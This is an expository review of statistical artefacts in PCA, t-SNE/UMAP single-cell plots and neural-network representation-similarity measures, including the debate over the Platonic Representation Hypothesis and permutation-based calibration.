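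The same mistake is possible in virology. Researchers measure how well antibodies raised against one influenza strain block another, and use multidimensional scaling to turn the results into a map. A two-dimensional map of the H3N2 strains predicted measurements left out of its construction, with a correlation of roughly 80%, and extra dimensions barely improved the predictions. Moore and Ahmed simulated such measurements from a random walk in 100 dimensions, and again found no benefit from giving the map more than two. The H3N2 map's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the virus evolves in only a few dimensions, and the map's makers had not said that it did.

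Moore and Ahmed propose two better tests of dimension. One runs PCA on the first half of the sequence and applies the same directions to the second half. In a random walk, the main direction of the first half is due to chance, so it loses most of its advantage over the other directions in the second half. The other test plots squared distance against the number of steps between two positions. For a random walk in d dimensions, the average grows linearly and individual values scatter around it by a fraction √(2/d), so little scatter means many dimensions. The annual averages for H3N2 followed a nearly straight line, which a random walk in fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely to produce.

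### Neural networks in training

According to the blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, Eliana Lorch used PCA to plot neural network training in 2016 and found oscillations that were hard to explain. In 2018, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the training of two image classifiers with a random walk. They trained a linear model for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-50-v2, a network with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps on the much larger ImageNet dataset. Running PCA on that many parameters was not feasible, so they first randomly projected the parameters into 30,000 dimensions.

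In the middle of training, ResNet's paths strongly resembled those of a random walk. The main difference was a larger first component, especially near the end. Steady drift would produce this, because the first component of a drifting walk follows the drift while the others remain cosines. The linear model's path was more directed than a random walk's at the start, and by the middle of training it looked more like that of a walk with a constant pull towards a minimum. Such a walk wanders freely at first and then stays at a fixed distance from the minimum, so its variance spreads more evenly over the components.

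These experiments from 2018 were on image classifiers, and larger networks may follow different paths. The experiments still show that we can't distinguish learning from a random walk by looking at the plot. The ResNet model classified 71% of its validation images correctly, although *The purposeful drunkard* suggests that a learning process that looks like a random walk isn't learning. In another experiment, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear model on artificial data and measured how quickly its steps shrank. A random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate produced very similar plots.

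### Phantom oscillations

Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that the problem extends well beyond random walks. Dyer and Kording's commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), explains that PCA produces waves from signals that are smooth in time or space, and from signals that are shifted copies of one another, even if the signals themselves don't oscillate.

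In smooth data, neighbouring moments have similar values. A slowly changing pattern also gives them similar weights, so their contributions add up to a large variance, while a rapidly alternating pattern gives them opposite weights, so their contributions cancel. The first component is therefore a slow wave. Each later component must be at right angles to the earlier ones, so it changes sign more often. The same argument holds in space, and Dyer and Kording note that researchers have long known that PCA of smooth images gives waves.

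Shifts work differently. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same single bump of activity, z(t). If they respond at the same moment, one component describes them all. Now suppose that neuron i has strength aᵢ and responds earlier by a small time τᵢ. Its activity is

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t),

where z′ is the slope of the bump. The slope is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, so PCA finds a second component with one peak and one trough. The next correction adds a third component with three lobes. Together they look like oscillations of increasing frequency, although every neuron rose and fell once. Such shifts are hard to avoid when researchers pool neurons from different recording sessions.

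A Lissajous curve is therefore not proof of a random walk either. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports that the vectors a small language model used to mark positions in a text gradually settled into Lissajous curves under PCA, and suggests that these vectors might look like a random walk. But smooth variation, where neighbouring positions have similar vectors, would be enough to produce the curves.

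### Turning points that mark real stages

In the discussion under *the purposeful drunkard*, one commenter warned against dismissing these curves altogether. The commenter argued that if a process develops in stages, PCA tends to make the first component a "developmental clock", while the second component turns at about the midpoint of development, which may be far from the midpoint in time. The commenter had seen this in a few systems but had only partly proved it, and advised readers to treat it with caution.

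If that is right, finding a turning point is uninformative, because every high-dimensional random walk has one. Its timing may matter, though. In a walk with equal steps, the second component turns halfway through the recording, so rerunning PCA on only the first half moves the turn to the quarter mark. A turn caused by a real change should stay near the same training step, and a measurement that doesn't involve PCA should change there too.

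Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) had such a measurement in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to infer a linear relation from a few examples and predict the next value. Each model's training data used a fixed set of M relations. A model could memorise these or learn ridge regression, a general method that also works on new relations. The researchers recorded all the models' predictions throughout training and ran a single PCA on them. At intermediate values of M, the models' paths first headed towards ridge regression and then turned towards memorisation.

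Carroll and colleagues write that they trust this turn only because it agrees with the models' error on new relations. The error fell while the paths approached ridge regression and rose after they turned away. It was lowest at about step 2,570 for M = 16 and step 14,700 for M = 128. PCA can't have caused this agreement, because the error is calculated without it and on different input sequences. All the models had the same initial parameters, learning rates and recording times, so these can't explain why the turn came later for larger M.

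Although the error confirmed the turn, the first two components explained only 27.5% of the variance, far less than in a random walk. The curves were also less stable than the error, and looked fairly different when Carroll and colleagues used only evenly spaced recordings, without the extra ones from early in training.

### Choosing a null model

In these comparisons, the random walk is a null model, meaning data that lacks the claimed structure but goes through the same analysis. To test a training path, a researcher can generate many random walks with the same number of steps, number of dimensions and step sizes as the real path, then centre and project them in the same way. The researcher then compares the shares of variance, the shapes and the timing of the turns. A result that the random walks often match is not evidence for a special process. *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026),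 a primer on brain recordings, includes validation against null models or held-out data in its checklist for PCA studies.

The null model has to keep the ordinary properties of the data, such as smoothness. Another commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* proposed shuffling the data to break their correlations and comparing the eigenvalues before and after. Shuffling whole positions in time would leave the eigenvalues unchanged, because the covariance matrix doesn't depend on the order of the positions. Shuffling each coordinate separately would destroy the smoothness, so even a random walk would be mistaken for a discovery. In a walk like the simulated one, the first component would explain about 61% of the variance before shuffling and well under 1% after.

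*Data-driven denoising in spinal cord fMRI with principal component analysis* describes a stricter null model for deciding how many components to keep. For each recorded signal, the researchers generated 50 artificial ones with the same distribution of values and nearly the same strength at each frequency, but with random timing. These signals are as smooth as the originals but on average uncorrelated with them. The researchers assembled 500 data sets from the artificial signals and compared their eigenvalues with those of the recorded data.

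Finding an adequate null model can take several attempts. Neuroscientists have used jPCA, a variant of PCA designed to find rotations, to argue that brain activity rotates during movements. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* reviews the dispute over whether the method creates the rotations. Mark Churchland and colleagues tested this possibility by shuffling neurons' responses between experimental conditions. Later researchers found that this shuffle couldn't identify trivial rotations, and proposed one that preserved the covariance between neurons. A more elaborate shuffle then supported the view that the dynamics were not a by-product of simpler features. That result left the interpretation open, because Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues argued that the rotations could come from waves of activity travelling across the brain.

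## The dispute over maps of single cells

Nearly every study in single-cell biology includes a t-SNE or UMAP plot, but researchers in the field disagree sharply about whether these plots are of any use. A single-cell data set is a table with one row per cell and one column per gene. Each entry is the number of RNA molecules detected from that gene in that cell, which indicates how active the gene was. Biologists usually rescale the counts, take logarithms, keep the genes that vary most, reduce the data to a few dozen principal components and run t-SNE or UMAP on those.

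Biologists interpret separate clusters of dots in the plot as cell types, and neighbouring clusters as related types. If cells from two experiments mix in the plot, biologists conclude that they have removed the technical differences between the experiments. They may also interpret a band of dots connecting two clusters as a path of development. Each interpretation assumes that the plot has preserved a particular property of the data.

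### Neighbours, distances and an elephant

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, checked those properties one by one. They found each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the space of selected genes and in the plot, then compared the two sets using the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all the cells in the two sets that appear in only one of them. The average distance was consistently above 0.7 for t-SNE and UMAP. At a distance of 0.7, two sets of 30 share about 14 cells.

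Neighbours in the principal components also matched those in gene space poorly, so some of this loss occurs before t-SNE or UMAP starts. Reducing the data to two dimensions loses more. Measured against the principal components alone, the average distance was above 0.8, which corresponds to at most about 10 shared neighbours out of 30.

To compare relations between cell types, Chari and Pachter took each type and ranked the others by their average distance from it. The rankings in the plots had a correlation of 0.4 or less with those in gene space. They also searched a set of mouse embryo cells for groups of three to eight cells that were all equally far apart, and found about 2.5 million such groups. Groups whose cells were close together looked the same in the UMAP plot as groups whose cells were far apart. This is expected because UMAP uses a separate scale for each point.

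These distortions can mislead researchers who choose software by looking at plots. Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreatic cells with two programs, MNN and Scanorama. The programs mixed the cells to a similar degree in gene space, but in the UMAP plots MNN appeared to have mixed them well and Scanorama hardly at all.

In the best-known part of the paper, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network called Picasso to arrange cells in any outline they chose, including an elephant, while preserving the distances between cells as well as possible. They scored the plots with two correlations. One compares the distances between cell types in the plot with those in gene space, and the other does the same for how widely each type is spread. On three data sets, the elephant plots scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on the first correlation and better on the second. Chari and Pachter concluded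 that the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP plots are arbitrary, and advised against using the plots even for exploration.

### The reply

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the elephant experiment and got the same results. Their objection is that both correlations measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They added four scores that measure neighbourhoods and clusters, and on all of them t-SNE and UMAP clearly beat both the elephant and a two-dimensional PCA plot:

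| Score | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when a cell's type is predicted from its 10 nearest neighbours in the plot | above 90% | below 62% |
| Share of the 10 nearest neighbours in gene space that the plot keeps | above 15% | below 5% |
| Silhouette score of the cell types in the plot | higher by more than 0.3 | |
| Agreement between clusters found in the plot and cell types, corrected for chance | higher by more than 0.25 | |

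The elephant is as good a picture of the cells as a UMAP plot only if the sole aim is to preserve distances. Lause and colleagues argue that this may be the wrong aim. They found that the silhouette score of the cell types was much lower in gene space than in the t-SNE and UMAP plots, which they attribute to distances becoming alike in high dimensions. Lee and Verleysen used the same reasoning to explain t-SNE's success. Multidimensional scaling is designed to preserve distances, but biologists seldom use it because it often fails to show the clusters.

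The silhouette result is the weakest of the four, because t-SNE can raise that score by exaggerating the gaps between real clusters. The accuracy of predictions from neighbours is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how wide those gaps are.

The right aim also depends on the biology. De Bodt and colleagues, including Kobak, compared six methods on four data sets. t-SNE preserved neighbourhoods best, while PCA and multidimensional scaling preserved the overall layout best. For cells from the mouse cortex, t-SNE and UMAP showed about a dozen families of cells but did not show how the families group into three major classes, which PCA showed clearly. A second data set came from brain organoids, small lumps of tissue grown in a dish, sampled as they developed. Its main structure was continuous change over time. UMAP and especially t-SNE broke this structure into clusters, while two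 methods designed for continuous structure recovered it.

### What the two sides actually disagree about

There is little conflict over exact neighbours. Lause and colleagues found that every method kept fewer than 40% of a cell's nearest neighbours, which means a Jaccard distance above 0.75 and agrees with the earlier finding. They also found that the cells replacing the lost neighbours are mostly of the same type. A plot can therefore be reliable about cells' types even when it is unreliable about which cells are neighbours.

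The two papers disagree on whether the plots make cell types harder to predict. Chari and Pachter found that a cell's neighbours in two dimensions predicted its label consistently worse than its neighbours in higher-dimensional representations. Lause and colleagues found that predictions from t-SNE and UMAP were at least as accurate as those from gene space. Both results may be correct, because the first test used 50 neighbours and the second used 10, and some of the data sets differed. Neither paper shows which difference matters.

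They also disagree about using the plots to explore data. Both sides accept that the plots distort distances, that nobody should do calculations on plot coordinates, and that any finding needs checking against the original data. Lause and colleagues think the plots are still a good source of hypotheses. Chari and Pachter reply, in effect, that a reader who can't tell which features are distortions has to study the method and the data at the same time. Lause and colleagues answered only the elephant argument, so the results on mixing and on distances between cell types stand.

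The labels used in the reply are also a problem, because they came from the original studies, which had found cell types by clustering the same gene data. A method that is good at reproducing clusters will score well against such labels whether or not the types are real. Chari and Pachter point out that two common software packages, Scanpy and Seurat, even use the same graph of nearest neighbours to find the clusters and to draw the plot. Seeing the clusters as islands in the plot therefore doesn't confirm them, because an error in the graph would affect both the clustering and the plot.

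Lause and colleagues acknowledged the problem and simulated a data set with known classes, modelled on one of the real ones. t-SNE and UMAP again separated the classes, while PCA and the elephant-shaped plot did not. The simulation removes the circularity from the comparison between methods, but it doesn't show that real cells fall into distinct types, because it assumed classes from the start. Chari and Pachter had one set of labels that weren't derived from gene activity. In an experiment with 96 drug combinations, molecular barcodes recorded which treatment each cell had received. These labels were harder to predict from the two-dimensional plots than from the higher-dimensional data, although a drug treatment need not produce a distinct type of cell.

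### Trustworthiness and continuity

General arguments about t-SNE and UMAP can't decide whether a given plot is sound, so researchers have developed ways to check a plot against its own data. The most common scores are trustworthiness, which penalises false neighbours, and continuity, which penalises missing ones. *Multidimensional scaling informed by F-statistic* gives the formula for trustworthiness as

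T(k) = 1 − [2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1))] · Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k).

Here N is the number of points and k is the neighbourhood size. For each point i, the inner sum covers every j that is among its k nearest points in the plot but not in the original data. The rank r(i, j) is j's position among i's neighbours in the original data, counting from the nearest. With k = 10, a false neighbour that ranks 11th in the original data adds 1 to the sum, and one that ranks 500th adds 490. Continuity instead covers the points that are among the k nearest in the original data but not in the plot, and uses their ranks in the plot.

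When k is less than half of N, the factor in front of the sum is 1 divided by the largest possible total, so the scores run from 0 to 1. With this scaling, even poor plots of large data sets can score high. For example, if there are 10,000 cells, k = 10, and all ten of every cell's neighbours in the plot are false but really rank about 100th, the average penalty is 90 and the trustworthiness is 1 − 180/19,969, or 0.991. Placing the dots at random would still give about 0.5. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, complain that values like these are hard to interpret for a single plot, and that it is unclear whether k should match the perplexity.

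Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, showed that a plot can score highly on quality measures and still badly misrepresent the data. They trained a neural network to imitate an existing plot, then to move the dots in ways likely to raise a chosen quality score. The dots often piled up at the edges, so a second program spread them into more plausible shapes, including rings and dumbbells that were not in the data. They ran 480 experiments on six data sets and measured 17 quality scores each time.

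In one experiment they started from a plot of handwritten digits made with Isomap, a method that preserves distances along a graph of neighbours. The fake version had no readable pattern, yet it scored 0.910 for trustworthiness, higher than the original's 0.763. When they started from a t-SNE plot of the digits, trustworthiness barely changed, from 0.951 to 0.935, but the share of points closer to the centre of their own class than to that of any other class fell from 0.804 to 0.515.

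Machado and colleagues conclude that a low score is a good reason to reject a plot, but a high score is not enough to accept one. They recommend combining scores that their method did not fake at the same time, such as trustworthiness and the correlation between original and plotted distances. Two of the most revealing scores need class labels, which brings back the circularity problem. They made the fake plots deliberately, and consider the chance of producing one by accident slim but not negligible.

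Neighbourhood scores also give little information about how whole clusters are arranged. Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026), in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, propose a score for this, based on the angles in triangles formed by points. They designed it for plots in which the clusters look distinct but their relative positions are arbitrary.

### scDEED and the reliability of each cell

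A score for the whole plot can't show which parts to distrust. Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, give each cell a score of its own and compare it with a null model. The procedure has six steps:

1. Shuffle the values of each gene among the cells, independently for every gene. This produces a second table in which no cell resembles another except by chance.
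2. Reduce both tables to the same number of principal components, if the original analysis did so.
3. Run t-SNE or UMAP on both with the same settings.
4. For each real cell, list the nearest half of all cells in the plot, in order, and the nearest half in the data before plotting, also in order. Measure the distance in the plot from the cell to every entry on each list. The correlation between the two series of distances is the cell's reliability score.
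5. Compute the same score for the shuffled cells.
6. Call a real cell dubious if its score is at or below the 5th percentile of the shuffled scores, and trustworthy if it is at or above the 95th. The rest get no label.

For example, suppose a cell's four nearest dots lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. If its four nearest neighbours in the data, in order, lie at plot distances 1, 3, 2 and 4, the score is 0.8. If they lie at 9, 8, 2 and 1, it is about −0.95. But adding the same amount to every distance does not change a correlation, so distances of 11, 13, 12 and 14 would also score 0.8.

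Xia and colleagues tested scDEED on a published t-SNE plot of 24,985 cells from *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal. At the original perplexity of 40, scDEED labelled 4.77% of the cells dubious and 92.84% trustworthy. One type of neuron appeared as two clusters with almost indistinguishable gene activity, and one of those clusters was made up of dubious cells. The researchers then searched for the perplexity that gave the fewest dubious cells, which was 230. At that setting, the two clusters merged and the share of dubious cells fell to 0.51%. The similar gene activity is the important evidence that the clusters belong together, because the new perplexity was chosen to minimise the number of dubious cells.

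The label "trustworthy" is weaker than it sounds, because a cell only has to do better than the shuffled cells, which have no structure. The label also depends on the neighbourhood size. When Xia and colleagues used the nearest 5% of cells instead of 50%, almost every *Hydra* cell counted as trustworthy. With the default setting, scDEED mainly detects misplaced clusters, not errors among close neighbours. Because it usually compares the plot with the principal components, it can't detect what PCA has already lost.

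Another program, EMBEDR, scores each cell with t-SNE's own measure of disagreement. By this score, most cells in the same *Hydra* plot were dubious. Xia and colleagues reject this result because it would make the published plot meaningless, but they are assuming that the plot is sound, which is what the programs are supposed to test.

### Displays of distortion

*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026) presents a software package, distortions, that draws the errors on the plot itself. Each dot becomes an ellipse, which shows how the method has deformed a small circle around that point. Large ellipses show where the plot has stretched the data, and long thin ones show where it has stretched them mostly in one direction. Map-makers use ellipses in the same way to show how a flat map deforms the globe.

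In a test with two groups of 500 points, one ten times as wide as the other, UMAP drew both at about the same size. The ellipses were smaller in the wide group, correctly showing that UMAP had compressed it relative to the other. Ellipses can therefore reveal when a map misrepresents how spread out a cluster is, which a neighbourhood score would miss.

Ellipses describe only gradual stretching, so the package has a separate test for tears. It flags pairs of neighbouring points that are unusually far apart in the plot given their original distance. If enough of a point's pairs are flagged, the package marks its neighbourhood as fragmented. Sankaran and colleagues tried this on 10,000 points from a three-dimensional scan of a mammoth skeleton, whose true shape is known. The package marked 425 neighbourhoods, many of them around the shoulders, which UMAP had pulled apart. UMAP seems to have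 flattened the skeleton by following distances along its surface. Whether that is an error depends on whether the reader cares about distance along the surface or straight-line distance.

They also compared two t-SNE plots of 2,000 *Hydra* cells. At a perplexity of 80, the fragmented neighbourhoods lay in the gaps between common cell types, so those gaps were partly artificial. At 500, the common types overlapped more accurately, but the plot scattered neighbours around its edge, where rarer types lay. A single count of bad cells, like the one scDEED minimises, hides this trade-off. *MEDAL* (2026) also reports that the best settings often differ between local and global quality measures. The fragmentation test has settings too, including how many neighbours must be flagged, and Sankaran and colleagues say there is no specific rule for choosing them.

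### Precision and recall of the neighbour graph

When an expected cluster is missing from a plot, the fault may lie in the graph of neighbours or in the layout. Van der Hoorn and colleagues distinguish the two by testing the graph before drawing the layout. They start with labels for the expected clusters. A point's precision is the share of its total link strength that goes to points with the same label. Its recall measures how much of its own class it is linked to. If a point has links of 0.9 and 0.6 to its own class and one of 0.5 to another, its precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

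If precision is low, the layout will place different classes close together. If recall is low, a class has few links holding it together and may break into pieces. If both are high and the cluster is still missing from the plot, the layout caused the problem. Larger neighbourhoods tend to bring in points from other classes, which lowers precision, so choosing the size by precision alone would lead to very small neighbourhoods. Neither measure shows whether the labels are correct, and if the labels came from clustering the same graph, precision is almost guaranteed to be high.

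### Repeated runs

t-SNE and UMAP both involve chance, so running them again can change the picture. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), Nylund, Correll and Padilla ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 data sets. They shifted, rotated and rescaled the plots to match one another as closely as possible, then measured the remaining differences. On some data sets the plots hardly varied, while on others even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run.

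They suggest plotting each point at its median position over all the runs, and drawing an ellipse around its average position to show how much it moves. This makes it easy to see when a cluster appears in only some runs or a point jumps between two clusters. The median plots did about as well as single runs on most quality scores.

Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that a pattern is real. Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP on points drawn from a three-dimensional Gaussian, which has no clusters. The median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to a single run, and it showed dense and sparse patches that came from noise in the sample. The patches recurred because every run used the same points.

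The researchers tried to expose such patterns by adding a little random noise to the data before each run, or by using a different subset of the points. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false patches with little effect on the quality scores, but larger amounts damaged local detail. Adding noise won't reveal every artefact, because t-SNE largely cancels independent noise in high dimensions and so can exaggerate the gap between two groups in every run.

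## Similarity scores that rise with model size

Measuring similarity on the original vectors avoids the distortions of a plot, but similarity measures have their own artefacts. With 1,024 items and 4,096 dimensions, one popular measure gives a score of about 0.8 out of 1 for two unrelated sets of random numbers. Researchers have used rising scores as evidence that neural networks become more alike as they grow, and they now disagree about how much of the rise is real.

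### Three ways to compare two models

Suppose two models process the same n items. The items may be photographs for both models, or photographs for one and their captions for the other. The first model produces vectors x₁, …, xₙ and the second produces y₁, …, yₙ. The two models' coordinates do not correspond, so similarity measures compare how the items relate to one another within each model.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products. After centring both sets of vectors, let K(i, j) = xᵢ · xⱼ and L(i, j) = yᵢ · yⱼ. Then

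CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² · Σ L(i, j)²),

where the sums cover all i and j, including i = j. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables of dot products. A high score means that pairs with a large dot product in one model tend to have a large one in the other. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling either set of vectors does not change it.

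Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of items in each model and correlates the two lists:

RSA = ρ(D_X, D_Y),

where ρ is usually Spearman's rank correlation. A score of 1 means that both models rank the pairs in the same order, from most alike to least alike. One of the lists can also come from a hypothesis, such as the distances between weekdays placed around a circle.

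The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares only neighbours. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the sets of the k items nearest to item i in the two models, the score is

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

If items share 3 of their 10 nearest neighbours on average, the score is 0.3. The score doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are or how the more distant items are arranged, so researchers call it a local measure and call CKA and RSA global.

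### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in training objectives, data and types of input. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and text are like the shadows because each is a partial record of the same world.

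Huh and colleagues support the idea with a proof for an idealised case. Some models are trained to distinguish observations that occur together from observations paired at random. Under mild conditions, the dot product of two observations' vectors in such a model measures how much more often the observations occur together than chance would predict. If images and text both recorded every event without loss, these frequencies would be the same for both, and so would the dot products. Real captions leave out much of what an image shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not strictly cover them.

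"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compares 78 vision models using mutual nearest neighbours. Models that did well on more tasks were more alike. The paper also includes a UMAP plot of the models, based on distances calculated from the similarity scores, so any bias in the scores would have carried over into the plot.

The second experiment compared vision models with language models on WIT, a data set of images and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the images a vision model represented as similar. The highest score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

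### The width effect

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One is width, the number of dimensions in a representation.

To see how, suppose that both models produce pure noise, with d independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1 for each item. An item's dot product with itself is a sum of d squares, so it is about d. The dot product of two different items is 0 on average, with a variance of d. In the numerator of CKA, the n comparisons of an item with itself each contribute about d × d, or nd² in total, while the other terms largely cancel. In the denominator, the squared entries of each table add up to about nd² from the self-comparisons and n²d from the other pairs. Therefore

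CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d).

With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 items, the score is 4,096/5,120, or 0.8. It arises entirely because every item resembles itself in both models. More items reduce the problem. The same noise would score 0.5 with 4,096 items and about 0.04 with 100,000.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give almost the same formula, d/(n + d + 1), as a special case of a formula for unequal widths. They also show that the effect can mislead in practice. They compared image-recognition networks with brain recordings (fMRI and MEG) of people looking at the same images, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. CKA fell only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. Debiased CKA, which corrects for the self-comparisons, was zero for the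 shuffled recordings. For the correctly matched recordings, it was slightly positive for fMRI but not for MEG.

Real representations are less extreme than noise because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average CKA when the items of one model are matched at random to those of the other:

√(P_X · P_Y) / (n − 1), where P = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

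The λs are the variances along a model's principal components, and P is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variance. If P is 50 for both models, the chance score with 1,024 items is about 0.05, however many dimensions the vectors have.

Width also inflates the score when two models are related. Gröger and colleagues constructed pairs of representations with a fixed true CKA below 1, and proved that the measured score approaches 1 as the width grows if the number of items stays the same.

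Mutual nearest neighbours have a much lower baseline. If two models are unrelated, each of an item's k nearest neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of items. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, regardless of the models' width. RSA, which leaves out the self-comparisons that inflate CKA, also stayed near zero in the noise experiments by Gröger and colleagues.

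### The depth effect

The other source of inflation is depth, the number of layers. A network produces a vector for each item at every layer, and researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 10 layers each give 100 comparisons, and two with 32 layers each give 1,024.

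Even if all the layers are unrelated, making more comparisons raises the maximum score. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,024 about 3.2. Layers within a model resemble one another, so the real effect is smaller, but it still grows with depth. Gröger and colleagues found that artificial models with 128 layers of noise had clearly higher maximum CKA scores than models with two. Deeper models are usually wider too, so the effects of depth and width often occur together.

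### Calibration by permutation

Gröger and colleagues correct both effects by comparing the score with what the same analysis gives when the items no longer match:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers, with the items correctly matched, and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the items of the second model, so that a photograph may be matched with the caption of another. Use the same shuffle for all layers.
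3. Compute the score for every pair of layers again, and keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Gröger and colleagues used 200 to 500 shuffles.
5. Sort the shuffled results together with the real one, and find the threshold τ that separates roughly the top 5% from the rest. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of the 201 values in ascending order.
6. If the real score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is 0.

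With a threshold of 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25, while a perfect score stays at 1. The shuffled results also give a p-value of (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real score and n is the number of shuffles.

The shuffle is a null model that keeps each model's width, depth and internal structure and removes only the match between items. Step 3 has to repeat the search over layers because, in the noise experiments, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

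If the models are unrelated, the real score will exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time. This guarantee assumes that the items are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several photographs of the same scene, the shuffles have to preserve the grouping.

### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 image–caption pairs from WIT. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and the vision models from five families. For each measure, the researchers calculated the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability ranking:

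| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in CKA weakened considerably, while the trend in shared neighbours hardly changed. A comparison of video and language models gave a similar result, although shared neighbours increased clearly only with the larger video models.

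All 204 model pairs still scored significantly above chance on both types of measure. Vision and language models therefore share some global structure, but calibrated CKA gives little evidence that they share more of it as they grow. The models also didn't agree on exact local distances. A version of CKA that counts only very close pairs of data points scored no better than chance for most model pairs.

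Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They consider it a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but not the reverse. Much of the original evidence still holds, since Huh and colleagues relied mainly on mutual neighbours. Gröger and colleagues also caution that similarity has no true scale to check against, so they report whether there is calibrated evidence for convergence and do not claim to prove or disprove it.

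### Does calibration remove too much?

Shi and colleagues argue that the loss of the CKA trend may itself be an artefact of calibrating a maximum over layers. For example, one pair of layers might score 0.4 with a chance level of 0.1, and another 0.5 with a chance level of 0.45. The maximum is 0.5 and the threshold is about 0.45, so the calibrated score is only 0.09. The first pair is far above chance but has no effect on the result.

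They tested this on four families of language models. Calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia. The trend disappeared or reversed where the chance level rose at least as fast as the raw score. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

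Their evidence has limits too. The LLaMA comparison covers only three model sizes, too few for a significant trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA trend, a result they had not predicted. They found that calibration barely changed the trend in debiased CKA, whereas Gröger and colleagues found that it removed the trend. This conflict may arise because one group measured the trend within model families and the other measured it across all the models.

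Preprocessing can matter even more. The original study clipped extreme values. With clipping, the correlations between similarity and model size for the BLOOMZ family at middle layers were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual neighbours, after subtracting the chance level. Without clipping, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. Artefacts can therefore still affect mutual-neighbour scores, despite their low baseline.

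*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important contrast is between relations and distances rather than between local and global structure. The paper compares models' minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the shortest possible total length of links. The overlap between these trees also grew with model size after calibration. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local result.

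### How local is local?

An item's 10 nearest neighbours in a pool of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and they may not be very similar to it. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the mutual-neighbour score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large pool, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

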